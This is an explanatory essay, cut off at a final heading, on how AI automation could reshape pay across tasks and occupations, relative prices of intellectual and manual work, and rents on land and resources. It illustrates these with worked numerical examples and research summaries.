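Suppose a firm sells letters of advice for $100 each. A letter takes one hour of drafting and one hour of judgement about what to advise. If we ignore rent and profit, the workers receive the whole price, or $50 an hour. Now suppose a machine can do the drafting for $2 a letter.

1. Each letter now needs one hour of human work instead of two, so the same workers produce twice as many.
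2. Firms have to lower the price to sell twice as many letters.
3. After paying $2 for the machine, they can spend the rest of the price on the hour of judgement.

If the elasticity of demand is the same at every price, the new price is:

price = $100 × 2^(−1 ÷ elasticity)

| Elasticity of demand | New price | Pay for an hour of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $71 | $69 |
| 1 | $50 | $48 |
| 0.5 | $25 | $23 |

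The same machine therefore raises pay for the remaining work by more than a third in one market and cuts it by more than half in the other. Pay for drafting falls to $2 an hour in both, because nobody will pay a person more than the machine costs. With an elasticity of 2, two skills that each earned $50 an hour now earn different amounts: $69 for the remaining work and $2 for drafting.

Next, suppose a machine can also do an hour's worth of judgement for $3. Pay for an hour of judgement then cannot stay above $3, and the price of a letter falls to about $5. A worker whose hourly pay had risen from $50 to $69 would lose more than 95% of it in one step. Pay could stay higher only where the law requires a person, customers insist on one, or there aren't enough machines to meet demand.

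Pay can rise much more before it falls in a job with more tasks. The next table is for a job with ten equally long tasks, which machines take over one at a time for a negligible fee.

| Tasks left to people | Hourly pay if elasticity is 2 | Hourly pay if elasticity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $50 | $50 |
| 5 | $71 | $25 |
| 2 | $112 | $10 |
| 1 | $158 | $5 |
| 0 | Close to zero | Close to zero |

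The two columns could describe two professions that are equally hard to learn and lose their tasks at the same speed. Steady technical progress would make workers in one profession very well paid for a while and impoverish workers in the other.

Pay also depends on which abilities AI improves. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) models firms in which machines pass the problems they can't solve to a person. Suppose AI is better than people at finding case law and worse at working out what a client wants. If it improves at case law, it stops passing on problems that the person couldn't have solved either. The person then spends more time on problems where they can help, and their pay rises. If AI improves at understanding clients, it stops passing on problems that the person could have solved, and their pay falls.

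That fall in pay is certain only if the person and the machine can combine partial answers, with one supplying the law and the other the client's wishes. If one of them has to solve the whole problem, progress in AI's weak area can raise pay too. The model treats everyone as identical, so it can't show who would gain.

### Losing the easy tasks or the hard ones

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) drops the assumption, used so far, that every worker can do every task. In their theory, someone who can do a hard task can also do easier ones, but not the reverse. Everyone in an occupation must do all the tasks that machines don't do, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter.

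If a machine takes over the easy tasks in a job, workers spend more of their time on the hard ones. Fewer people are good enough to do the job, so employment falls and those who still qualify earn more. If the machine takes over the hard tasks instead, more people can do the job, so employment rises and pay falls.

To test this, Autor and Thompson measured how much expertise a task requires by the words in its official description, on the theory that experts use terms that are rare and mostly confined to one field. "Luminance", for example, is almost 1,000 times rarer than "color". They then compared US task lists from 1977 and 2018, using a language model to match tasks that had the same meaning but different wording. The comparison showed, for instance, that file clerks had stopped operating keypunch machines and started entering data into computers. They compared these changes with pay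 and employment in 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018.

Two kinds of clerk show the pattern best. Pay is per hour, adjusted for inflation.

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks' pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Accounting clerks employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Inventory clerks' pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |
| Inventory clerks employed | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |

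Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did many routine tasks, so ranking jobs by exposure would have led to much the same forecast for both. But software took over the accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic, leaving them to investigate discrepancies. It took over the inventory clerks' tracking and price calculations, which had required training, and left them to count and stock shelves. In 1980, inventory clerks had been paid more than accounting clerks.

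Across all the occupations, a one-standard-deviation rise in required expertise was associated with 18% higher pay, but few occupations changed nearly that much. A more realistic rise of a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade was associated with about 1.8% higher pay and 5% lower employment. The number of tasks had a separate effect. A 10% increase in tasks was associated with about 3% higher pay and 14% higher employment.

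These averages are a poor guide to the pay of any one occupation. Changes in expertise explain only about 4% of the differences in pay growth that remain after accounting for the number of tasks and the broad type of occupation. The measure of expertise is also crude. For example, it gives executives low scores because their task descriptions use vague, ordinary words such as "prepare plans".

Something other than automation could have changed both the tasks and the pay, so Autor and Thompson looked at routine tasks, which computers took over in many occupations at once. They calculated how much expertise each occupation would have required if all its routine tasks from 1977 had disappeared. Relative pay fell in occupations where the routine tasks had been the hard ones and rose where they had been the easy ones, as the theory predicts.

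The employment result was clear only without four occupations that had shrunk dramatically, including telephone operators. Bank tellers were missing from the test because all their tasks counted as routine, and the calculation works only if some non-routine tasks remain. The theory therefore works better for jobs that machines change than for jobs they nearly eliminate.

Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because software made each clerk more productive and firms already had all the bookkeeping they wanted. They also can't say with confidence how much of a change in pay went to people already in the job and how much came from different people doing it, so some of the clerks of 1980 may never have received the 39% rise. Inventory jobs probably grew partly because online shopping increased the need for warehouses.

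### Different effects on people who do the same task

A task can be hard for one occupation and easy for another. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson describe proofreading as a minor chore for a professor but a skilled part of an editorial assistant's job. Software that proofreads could therefore raise the professor's pay and lower the assistant's.

Automation's effect on a job can also reverse over time. Amazon's inventory systems took over most of the thinking in warehouse work, which made the jobs easier to enter. The company now plans to have robots do much of the lifting and moving, which could leave fewer jobs but make them more technical and better paid.

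Automating a task can affect people with the same job title differently. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) gives the example of two lawyers, one best at processing documents and the other best with clients. When software processes the documents, the first loses an advantage and the second spends more time on what they do best.

To estimate how common this is, Freund and Mann needed to know how good individuals are at particular tasks, which no survey records. They inferred it from the jobs and pay of people in a long-running US survey. For example, if someone has worked as both a software engineer and an economist, Freund and Mann could estimate how well that person codes from their pay as an engineer, and then how well they write from their pay as an economist. They used these estimates to project what would happen if language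 models took over information processing.

In the projection, office workers who are best at processing information move to other occupations and lose pay, while those who are better at serving customers or coordinating people stay and earn more. The biggest gains go to people who used to avoid office jobs because they were bad at the paperwork. So a receptionist who is good with visitors and slow with forms faces less risk than the exposure score for receptionists suggests.

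Freund and Mann hold the price of each occupation's output fixed to isolate the effect of changing tasks. Their projection therefore leaves out price falls like those in the letters example, so some of the workers they project to gain could still lose overall.

### Why the neighbouring tasks matter

In the examples so far, a firm can automate each task separately. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) argue that AI often takes over several consecutive steps together. A data scientist might define a question, find data, analyse it, write a report and present it. AI can do the three middle steps in one go, and the data scientist checks only the report.

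Suppose AI gets each of those three steps right 90% of the time. Requesting and checking an attempt takes the data scientist 10 minutes, and they try again if it fails:

expected time = 10 minutes ÷ (success rates of all the steps multiplied together)

| Who finds the data | Time to find it | Time for AI to do the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data scientist | 5 minutes | 10 ÷ 0.9² = 12.3 minutes | 17.3 minutes |
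| AI, with a separate check | 10 ÷ 0.9 = 11.1 minutes | 12.3 minutes | 23.4 minutes |
| AI, with one check at the end | No separate time | 10 ÷ 0.9³ = 13.7 minutes | 13.7 minutes |

The data scientist can find data in less than half the time it takes to have AI find it and then check the result. But letting AI do this step is still quicker overall, because adding it to the other steps AI does requires no extra check. So a skill can lose its value while people are still better at it, if it is used just before or after tasks that AI does well.

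Chaining can also make the change sudden. In one example from Demirer and colleagues, a firm needs an expert for a short, difficult step and a less skilled worker for a long, easy one. As AI improves, the firm's costs fall gradually at first. Then it becomes cheaper to have AI do both steps and the less skilled worker check the result. This switch happens while AI still gets the expert's step right only about one time in five.

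The cheaper arrangement works because attempts cost little and the less skilled worker is assumed in the model to be able to recognise a bad result. In legal research, less skilled workers often can't do this.

To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues combined records of Claude use with task lists for 872 occupations. An AI model had put the tasks in each list in a plausible working order. Tasks that people gave to Claude were next to each other more often than expected by chance. Similar tasks were also more likely to go to AI in occupations where AI did the neighbouring tasks. However, the chains of consecutive AI tasks were short, averaging 1.45 tasks.

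Occupations whose tasks suitable for AI were scattered among other tasks used AI less than others with the same exposure, but only when tasks that need extra software counted as suitable. This could explain why AI helps more with lecturing than with tutoring. A lecturer can hand over the research, slides and examples as one block, while a tutor does this work between a student's questions. But the data cover only one company's product and don't prove that the order of tasks caused the differences.

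The number of tasks matters as well as their order. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Alex Imas considers a firm that could spend $10 million to automate one task. The firm saves the whole wage if that is the only task left in a job, but still needs the worker if 19 others remain. Suppose the firm employs 1,000 people at $60,000 each. Automating the last task saves $60 million a year, while automating one of twenty equal tasks saves at most $3 million, and only if the firm can rearrange the work to need 50 fewer people.

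For this reason Imas worries more about truck drivers than about management consultants, although consultants score higher on exposure. Driving makes up most of a long-haul driver's job, while a consultant analyses data, presents findings and builds relationships with clients. Few occupations are as narrow as the driver's, though. Freund and Mann sorted work into 38 kinds of task and found that workers spent more than half their time on one kind in only 2% of occupations.

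Imas also describes a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which automating part of a job improves the rest by giving the worker more time for it. Suppose the value of a consultant's work is the quality of the analysis multiplied by the quality of the client meetings, and each hour spent on either adds 1 to its quality. One hour on each gives a value of 1 × 1 = 1. If a machine does the analysis at a quality of only 0.6, the consultant can spend both hours in client meetings, and the value rises to 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. In practice, a second hour with a client rarely adds as much as the first, so the gain would usually be smaller.

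A reader replied to Imas with a warning for office workers based on this model: "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not." The ten-task example follows the same pattern when demand is elastic.

### Four marks of a skill that could gain value

*How not to lose your job to AI*, a career guide by Benjamin Todd for 80,000 Hours, lists four traits of skills that are likely to become more valuable. Each trait corresponds to a condition in the examples above, and the guide also describes a case that lacks most of these traits.

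| Mark | In economic terms | A case that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds it hard | AI is a poor substitute | Routine translation |
| People need it to put AI to use | It is a complement to AI | Making bespoke suits by hand |
| People want far more of what it produces | Demand is elastic | Filing tax returns |
| Others find it hard to learn | The supply of workers responds slowly | Serving in a fancy restaurant |

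The marks are most useful in combination. A tailor of bespoke suits has a skill that AI can't easily copy, but AI doesn't increase demand for suits. Todd expects pay for such work to rise roughly in line with incomes generally. An electrician who specialises in data centres does better on all four marks, because AI companies need data centres and electricians take years to train.

Whether something is hard for AI is the least stable of the four. In mid-2025 Todd wrote that AI could do only about an hour of software work at a time, and recommended skills that involve long, messy projects. The best public models have since reached up to 27 hours on checkable tasks. Messy work is still harder for them, but a student would have been wrong to treat length alone as protection.

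### How long a peak lasts

The fourth mark conflicts with the first. A skill that takes years to learn has fewer competitors, but AI also has those years to improve at it. Suppose a skill pays $69 an hour instead of $50, which is $38,000 more over a 2,000-hour year, and each year of training costs $38,000 in fees and lost earnings. If a student starts training today and the high pay lasts eight years from now, a one-year course leaves the student $228,000 better off. A four-year course only breaks even, and a seven-year course loses $228,000. With these figures, the high pay has to last twice as long as the training, counting from the first day of the course, for the student to break even.

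Todd therefore advises caution about starting a PhD or a medical degree, but makes exceptions for people who can do useful work while they study or who expect slower progress in AI. An apprentice electrician is in a better position than a full-time student because apprentices earn a wage while they train.

Programming has already had one such peak. In *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?*, 80,000 Hours recalls advising people to learn to code about ten years ago. Software jobs then grew rapidly for years, so those who followed the advice did well. 80,000 Hours now considers the case for learning to code much less clear. Todd suggests that years of learning to code may have become less valuable, but that a month or two may have become more valuable because AI lets a beginner do more.

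Nobody knows how long the next peaks will last. Todd cites a model by Epoch AI in which average wages rise about tenfold by 2037 and then collapse as machines take over the last tasks. In the same model, wages keep rising if 1% of tasks stay with people permanently. Because the forecast depends so heavily on that 1%, it is a weak basis for choosing a seven-year course.

### Whether retraining flattens the peaks

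The main objection to forecasts of sharply unequal pay between tasks is that people will move into the better-paid work. If judgement pays $69 an hour and drafting pays $2, drafters will learn judgement, and so will people from other occupations, just as newcomers once crowded into hand weaving. To see how much difference this makes in the first example, suppose that, before the machine arrived, half the workers only drafted and the other half only exercised judgement.

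| Who can do the judgement | Pay if elasticity is 2 | Pay if elasticity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only those who did it before | $98 | $98 |
| The former drafters too | $69 | $23 |
| Anyone, with other jobs paying $50 | $50 | $50 |

If the drafters can't switch, the firm can't produce more letters. The price stays at $100, of which $2 covers the machine and $98 goes to the people with judgement. Once the drafters retrain, output doubles and the price falls. In the last row, people move freely between occupations, so pay returns to $50 and the number of jobs adjusts instead. Total hours of human work rise by about 85% if the elasticity of demand is 2 and fall by about 31% if it is 0.5.

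So retraining can remove a peak completely, even if no machine ever learns the skill, but it takes time. With an elasticity of 2, if the number of workers grows by 10% a year from the point where pay is $69, pay takes six to seven years to return to $50. Someone who needs four years to train would start work at about $56. Peaks last longer where training is slow, where a profession limits the number of licences, or where few people have the necessary talent.

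Retraining does less for the lowest-paid workers. When workers leave a badly paid occupation, pay for those who stay normally recovers because their work becomes scarcer. But if a machine does the same work for $3, pay stays at $3 however many people leave. The workers who most need to change occupations may also be the least able to. Autor and Thompson observe that new kinds of expertise usually benefit people other than those whose skills have lost value, and that factory workers displaced by machines rarely became programmers.

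They also warn officials against retraining workers just because their occupation is exposed to AI, since pay in some exposed occupations will rise. In 1980 such a programme might have moved accounting clerks out of a job whose pay was about to rise by 39%. But about a third of those jobs disappeared, so some clerks would have needed retraining, and a forecast for the whole occupation couldn't have identified which ones.

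## The price of intellectual products against manual services

When AI makes one kind of work cheaper, pay can also change in occupations where machines take on no new tasks. In 1996, Paul Krugman predicted that these changes would favour manual work. *White Collars Turn Blue*, his essay for The New York Times Magazine written as if in 2096, argues that whatever becomes abundant also becomes cheap, so an economy that gets extremely good at something ends up with few people doing it. America had become so good at growing food that it had hardly any farmers. By 2096, Krugman wrote, it would be so good at processing routine information that traditional office workers would have almost disappeared.

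The table compares the essay's forecasts, apart from those about natural resources, with events so far.

| Krugman's forecast | Situation in 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Routine information work loses its value | AI does much of it cheaply, but many people still work in offices | Partly met |
| Manual trades gain on office work | Pay is high on some building sites | Open |
| AI lacks common sense, so there are no robot plumbers | AI does expert office work, but nobody sells a robot plumber | Unmet for AI, met so far for plumbers |
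| Degrees add little to pay | US graduates still earn much more than other workers | Unmet |
| Creators live from fame because copies are free | Companies still sell software by subscription | Unmet for software, open for artists |
| Face-to-face work revives big cities | Many more people can work from home | Open |

The routine share of cognitive jobs was falling long before modern AI. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) cites estimates that it fell from 49% in 1976–1989 to about 35% in 2018.

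Some of the best evidence for the trades comes from the boom in building data centres. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that construction workers on these projects earn about $81,800 a year on average, 32% more than on other projects. But that premium could disappear when the boom ends, and Krugman's forecast was about manual work in general.

In the essay's imagined future, jobs that require six or twelve months' training, such as carpentry, pay nearly as much as jobs that require a master's degree and more than those that require a PhD. When Krugman revisited the forecast in his 2011 Truthout column, the evidence showed at most that US graduates' pay advantage had stopped growing.

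Krugman also expected musicians to earn little from recordings, which would mainly advertise their concerts, and expected programmers to face the same problem. But AI companies can still charge for software. He and colleagues' company, for example, pays for coding tools.

In 2017, Krugman wrote that there had been more progress in something like AI than expected, but that the point about cognitive and manual jobs "seems to stand" (quoted in DeLong, 2017, *Should-Read*). The point has held so far, though not for the reason in the essay, which assumed that AI would keep failing at anything beyond simple information processing. If AI can do expert work too, office workers have more to fear than Krugman thought, and plumbers are safe only while robots lag behind.

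### An economy with two products

Cheaper software can raise repairers' pay. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, half programmers and half repairers. Each can make one unit of software or do one repair in an hour, and people always want equal amounts of the two. Then AI lets a programmer make ten units an hour.

1. One unit of software and one repair now take 1.1 hours of work together, instead of 2.
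2. In an hour, the 100 workers can therefore produce 100 ÷ 1.1 = 90.9 of each, which is 82% more than before.
3. About 91 of them have to do repairs, and only 9 write software.
4. If workers can change jobs freely, an hour pays the same in both. A repair then costs ten units of software.

The table also shows what happens if nobody can change jobs. It gives pay in pairs, each with one unit of software and one repair.

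| | Before | Workers can move | Workers can't move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs produced per hour | 50 | 91 | 50 |
| Software's share of spending | 50% | 9% | Close to zero |
| Programmer's hourly pay | 0.5 pairs | 0.91 pairs | Close to zero |
| Repairer's hourly pay | 0.5 pairs | 0.91 pairs | Almost 1 pair |

When workers can switch between the two occupations, repairers earn 82% more without working any faster, because customers have to pay them enough to keep them from becoming programmers. This is the Baumol effect. Programmers also earn 82% more, even though software has become a much smaller share of the economy.

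If nobody can switch jobs, the programmers can make 500 units of software an hour, but there are only 50 repairs to go with them. Programmers compete to sell the 50 units that people want, and the price of software falls to almost nothing. Nearly all the income goes to repairers. Total output doesn't rise, so the repairers gain only what the programmers lose.

Partial retraining may not end the software surplus. If 20 of the 50 programmers become repairers, the economy can do 70 repairs but still makes 300 units of software. The surplus lasts until about 41 programmers have moved. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) reports a similar result from a fuller model, in which replaceable workers' pay keeps falling if they can't move into the sector that builds AI.

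Moving between office jobs is easier than moving from an office job to a trade. *The Skill Content of AI* (Wong, 2026) reports that IKEA retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior design consultants when its chatbot was resolving about 47% of customer inquiries.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, conclude from their model that governments should start taxing AI and subsidising manual work when office workers begin to consider manual jobs.

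Baumol effects appear clearly in past prices. Wong cites estimates that the prices of health care, education and personal services have risen 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points a year faster than consumer goods prices since 1950. Over 70 years, that makes these services roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times as expensive relative to consumer goods. Many of them are not manual, so a nurse or teacher might gain from cheap software as much as a plumber does.

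### Pay limited by the cost of computing

In the two-product economy, repairs always need people. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) uses the model that Bara adapted, but without that assumption, to work out what happens to pay.

The theory divides work into *bottleneck work* and *supplementary work*. Bottleneck work, which might include producing energy, feeding people and doing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. If it doesn't expand, its price rises without limit. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, which might include hospitality, design and customer support.

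Computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, although people may do some of it alongside them. If people alone repaired power lines, for example, the price of repairs would rise as the economy grew, until using computers became cheaper. People keep doing some supplementary work because it pays too little to justify the cost of computing.

In both kinds of work, as in the letters example, the cost of the machine limits pay:

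highest hourly pay = computing needed to replace an hour of work × price of computing

Suppose a unit of computing costs $2. If it takes 5 units to replace an hour of bookkeeping and 40 to replace an hour of plumbing, a bookkeeper can earn at most $10 an hour and a plumber at most $80. So manual work could keep a higher price even after robots can do it, provided it needs more computing. Employers in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) similarly offer a worker what hiring that worker would save them in machine rental.

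In the long run, pay stops rising while the economy keeps growing. Suppose all human work is worth as much as 100 units of computing. If the economy also has 100 units of computing, workers receive half of all income. If computing grows to 9,900 units, their share falls to 1%, although their pay buys as much as before.

Restrepo nevertheless expects total wages to be higher than before AI. A group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce as much as they used to. If they earned less than that in the wider economy, moving them to the zone would increase total output, which is impossible if the economy is already efficient. This argument applies only to average pay, so a bookkeeper's pay could still collapse.

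The theory depends on several assumptions:

- Computers can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing. If some bottleneck work will always need people, pay for it can keep rising.
- Computing grows without limit.
- Markets are competitive, so workers receive the full value of what they add.
- Doubling all inputs doubles output, so a small zone without AI would be as productive per person as the old economy.
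- Only computing and human skill are scarce. If land or energy is scarce too, the zone has to compete with the AI economy for it, and total wages could fall.

The first and last assumptions are the easiest to doubt. Restrepo applies the first even to therapy, arguing that enough computing could make up for the lack of a human touch.

The path to this outcome depends on what holds automation back. Pay changes gradually if computing is scarce, but in jumps if computing is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms. In the second case, some skills would be worth far more than others for a time. Workers whose tasks AI can't yet do may earn large premiums, then lose them suddenly when it learns the last of those tasks.

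### When customers want a person

Some customers may refuse a machine no matter how much computing it uses. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas uses the term *relational sector* for goods and services whose value comes partly from a person's involvement, such as nursing, teaching, hospitality and handmade goods. As AI makes other things cheap, people have more money left over, and Imas expects them to spend much of it in this sector.

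Unlike the Baumol effect, this mechanism works through income. Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today, partly because people spent little of their extra income on food. Imas cites research in which rising incomes explain over 75% of such shifts between industries and changes in relative prices about a quarter.

Richer people already buy more of what the relational sector offers. The highest-earning fifth of US households spent about 4.3 times as much as the lowest-earning fifth in 2022, and the ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid 44% more for an art print made by a person when it was the only copy, but only 21% more when the print was made by AI.

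This is suggestive, but a restaurant bill also pays for food and rent, and art prints are weak evidence about nursing. Imas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that economists don't yet have data on how much customers would pay to keep a person involved in each service. Imas's claim covers only rich countries, and it could hold even if workers' share of total income fell.

Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, replies that inventors keep creating new things to buy. Rich people in the Middle Ages spent more on human performers than poor people did. The share of spending that goes to singers is still close to zero, though the medieval pattern might have suggested that a much richer society would spend most of its money on them. This is also a problem for Krugman's idea that creators will live from fame, since such a small share can support few of them. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury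 in the long run?*, by Trammell, shows that even a mild preference for human-made goods could keep labour's share of income high if machine-made goods became plentiful enough. But Trammell mainly expects new machine-made goods to prevent this.

Customers also need an income. Suppose everyone spends 30% of their income on human services, and other products need no workers. Workers then receive 30% of all income. But if the owners of machines invest 80% of their income in more machines and spend 30% of the rest on human services, workers' share drops to about 8%. In *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) expect most of the demand to come from rich buyers and from institutions that need someone to hold responsible. Such demand could support high prices but few jobs.

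Buyers may also be unable to tell whether a person was involved. McGurk and Khachaturov note that reliable detection of AI text is still disputed, and that a digital record of a file's edits doesn't prove that a person's judgement mattered. They propose certificates that state who made the final decision and who is liable, but warn that the platforms issuing them could keep much of the premium for human work. Customers can see a nurse or a barista, so this problem mostly affects intellectual products. If people pay extra for human work, in-person services will probably benefit more than books or designs.

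### Why more intelligence may add less and less

Kording and Marinescu give a reason for physical work to keep its value even if customers don't care who does it. They distinguish intelligence work, which someone could do remotely, from physical work, which includes surgery and classroom teaching. Better teaching materials help, but someone still has to run the class, so each further improvement helps less. They call this *intelligence saturation*. With their baseline figures, the economy's output is:

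output = (0.2 × P^(−2/3) + 0.8 × I^(−2/3))^(−3/2)

P is the amount of physical work and I is the amount of intelligence work. If both start at 1, output is 1. Raising I to 10 while P stays at 1 raises output to 4.4, and raising I to 100 raises output to 8.7. However large I becomes, output can't exceed 11.2.

A limit of eleven times today's output would still allow an enormous change. The limit also depends on the weight given to physical work. Kording and Marinescu use 0.2 as an illustration, and with 0.35, which they also try, the limit falls to about 4.8.

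As AI takes over intelligence work, people move into physical work. Cheap intelligence makes each of them more productive, but more of them share the same buildings and equipment. In the baseline simulation, average pay therefore rises at first and then falls. In that version of the model, pay rises as long as automation increases output by a larger percentage than it increases the share of workers in physical jobs. For example, pay rises if output grows by 10% and that share grows by 5%.

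Investment can prevent pay from falling. Pay rises further before it falls if the economy has twice as much physical equipment. If the amount of AI doubles every six months during the transition, pay eventually levels off instead of falling.

The evidence cited for saturation includes a Danish study in which chatbots saved workers about 3% of their time, but this is weak evidence about the much more capable systems of late 2026. Demirer and colleagues found that coding rose much more than software releases did. This is better evidence, though the bottleneck in that case was mostly other office work.

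### What could reverse the result

Fast progress in robotics would make manual services cheap too. If repairers in the two-product economy also became ten times as productive, a repair would again cost one unit of software. Kording and Marinescu cite figures showing that the average industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, after inflation, or roughly 5% a year. The price of having AI do a given task has fallen much faster, halving about every six months. But better AI can make existing robots more useful, so robots could catch up faster than the fall in hardware prices suggests.

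Software could also replace some manual services. A video call can replace a visit to a doctor, and a sensor that detects a small leak can prevent a large repair. In Kording and Marinescu's simulations, pay is higher after full automation of intelligence work than before it when the elasticity of substitution between physical and intelligence work is 0.5. At 0.9, pay ends up much lower, although total output is higher. They suggest governments could protect pay, but lose some output, by taxing virtual substitutes for in-person services during the transition.

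Finally, people might want much more software when it gets cheap. The next table no longer assumes that they always want equal amounts of software and repairs, but it still assumes that programmers have become ten times as productive.

| Elasticity of substitution | Software's share of spending if workers can move | Programmers' pay relative to repairers' if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | Close to zero |
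| 0.5 | 24% | One-tenth |
| 1 | 50% | Equal |
| 2 | 91% | 3.2 times |

If workers can move between software and repair work, a repair still costs ten units of software in every row of the table. The price of a repair can therefore rise tenfold relative to software even while most people work in software.

Demand for computing gives some support to the lower rows. Computing's share of the economy had been falling even as the number of transistors grew about a trillionfold. But Patel points out that an H100 chip costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, even though newer chips are better, because people have found more valuable uses for it.

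Strong demand for intellectual products helps programmers only while writing software still requires them. If AI can write software alone, spending on software goes to the owners of the computers, even if it makes up 91% of all spending.

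## The price of land, energy and raw materials

Companies can build more computers, so competition may eventually limit what the owners of computers earn. The supply of land in central London is fixed, and producers can expand the supply of electricity, copper and chips only slowly. If AI makes most other things cheap, the owners of whatever stays scarce could collect a large part of the gain or hardly any of it.

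### A resource nobody can copy

Suppose an economy combines produced inputs (machines, software and any work that machines can also do) with a fixed resource such as land. At first the resource earns 5% of all income. Then the produced inputs grow tenfold while the amount of land stays the same. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two:

output = (0.95 × K^r + 0.05 × R^r)^(1/r), where r = (elasticity − 1) ÷ elasticity

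K is the amount of produced inputs and R is the amount of the resource. Both start at 1, so output is 1 and the resource's owners receive 0.05 in rent. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1:

1. The sum in brackets is 0.95 ÷ 10 + 0.05 = 0.145.
2. Output is 1 ÷ 0.145 = 6.9.
3. The resource's share of income is its part of that sum, 0.05 ÷ 0.145 = 34%.
4. Its rent is 34% of 6.9, or about 2.4, which is almost fifty times the original 0.05.

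With an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes K^0.95 × R^0.05. Output rises to 10^0.95 ≈ 8.9 times its initial level. The resource's share of income stays at 5%, so its rent also rises about ninefold.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Resource's share of income | Rise in rent | Change in pay per unit of produced input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.3 | 1.6% | 3 times | −3% |
| 1 | 8.9 | 5% | 9 times | −11% |
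| 0.5 | 6.9 | 34% | 48 times | −52% |

Rent rises in every row, even where the resource's share of income falls. The last column matters to anyone whose work a machine can also do, because that work competes with the produced inputs. Scarce land could halve such a worker's pay even as the economy becomes seven times as rich.

*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) argues that cheaper production raises rents only if it leaves people with more to spend on goods in fixed supply, such as land. A household might spend $400 a month on things whose price then halves. If its elasticity of demand is 0.5, it now spends $283 and has $117 left over, perhaps to bid for a flat nearer the centre. If the elasticity is 2, it buys four times as much, spends $800, and has $400 less for everything else, including rent.

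### Krugman's forecast and a famous bet

The first forecast in Krugman's 1996 essay for The New York Times Magazine was that resource prices would soar, because two billion people in Asia wanted to live as people in the West did and the Earth is finite. This reasoning had little to do with computers. By 2096, Krugman imagined, the super-rich would mostly be owners of "prime land or mineral rights", and fees for pollution and congestion would amount to more than 30% of the economy.

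*From boom to bust* (Jacks 2024) tracks 42 commodities and finds that the last long upswing in their prices began in 1996, the year of Krugman's essay. That upswing peaked in 2010 and had nearly ended by 2023. Over the long run, prices have risen by at most about half a percent a year after inflation: in 2023 they were 41% higher than in 1900, 47% higher than in 1950 and 16% higher than in 1975. Krugman's forecast still has seventy years to run, but so far commodity prices have not been "soaring", and the largest fortunes of 2026 still come mostly from technology.

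In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that the prices of five metals Ehrlich had chosen (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) would rise faster than inflation over ten years. Their prices fell by 36% after inflation (Pooley and Tupy, 2020, *Luck or insight?*), and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque.

The Simon–Ehrlich bet could have had a different winner in a different decade, though people often cite it as proof that resources don't run short. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) replayed the bet for all 98 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of them, with an average gain of 10.5%, and the actual bet fell in one of his 15 worst periods. Our World in Data finds that Simon and Ehrlich would each have won about half the decades, and that the prices of the five metals in the bet have changed little overall since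 1900.

Pooley and Tupy prefer to measure prices in hours of work. Simon wins 54.2% of the time by that measure, according to Human Progress' *Luck or insight?* If the real price of copper rises by 10% while real wages rise by 20%, a worker can buy the same copper with 8% less work. This is a sensible measure of what workers can afford, but a gain like this one depends on wages continuing to rise. If automation held wages down, metals could become harder to afford even if mining didn't change.

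### Why metals get cheaper again and city land often doesn't

High prices give people reasons to use less of a metal and find more of it. Power companies can use aluminium instead of copper for cables, and telephone companies replaced copper wire with glass fibre. Recyclers collect more scrap. Mining companies look for new deposits, and better methods let them work ores that were once too poor to be worth mining.

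All of this takes time, so the elasticity of substitution starts low and rises. Jacks (2017), in the original version of the commodity study, links the long upswings to periods when countries industrialised and built cities faster than mines and oil fields could expand. The results also differ by commodity. Grains, aluminium and iron ore have become cheaper since 1900. Oil and natural gas have become more expensive, and copper has trended upwards since 1950. A forecast for natural resources as a whole is therefore not much use to someone buying a particular one.

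People who buy land in a city are mostly paying for its location. Unlike copper, which a mining company can ship from Chile to London, land can't be moved. Builders can substitute for land by adding floors, but planning rules often stop them. As a city gets richer, more people compete to live near its jobs.

Even so, city land hasn't always become more expensive. The economists Katharina Knoll, Moritz Schularick and Thomas Steger found that real house prices in 14 rich countries were roughly flat from 1870 to the middle of the twentieth century and then rose strongly, with land accounting for about 80% of the rise after the Second World War. Railways and cars had earlier brought a lot of new land within reach of city jobs. Driverless cars could do the same if people can work or sleep on the way, and so could remote work. But if AI replaces remote office jobs first, the remaining jobs may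 be ones people have to live near.

### Electricity near data centres

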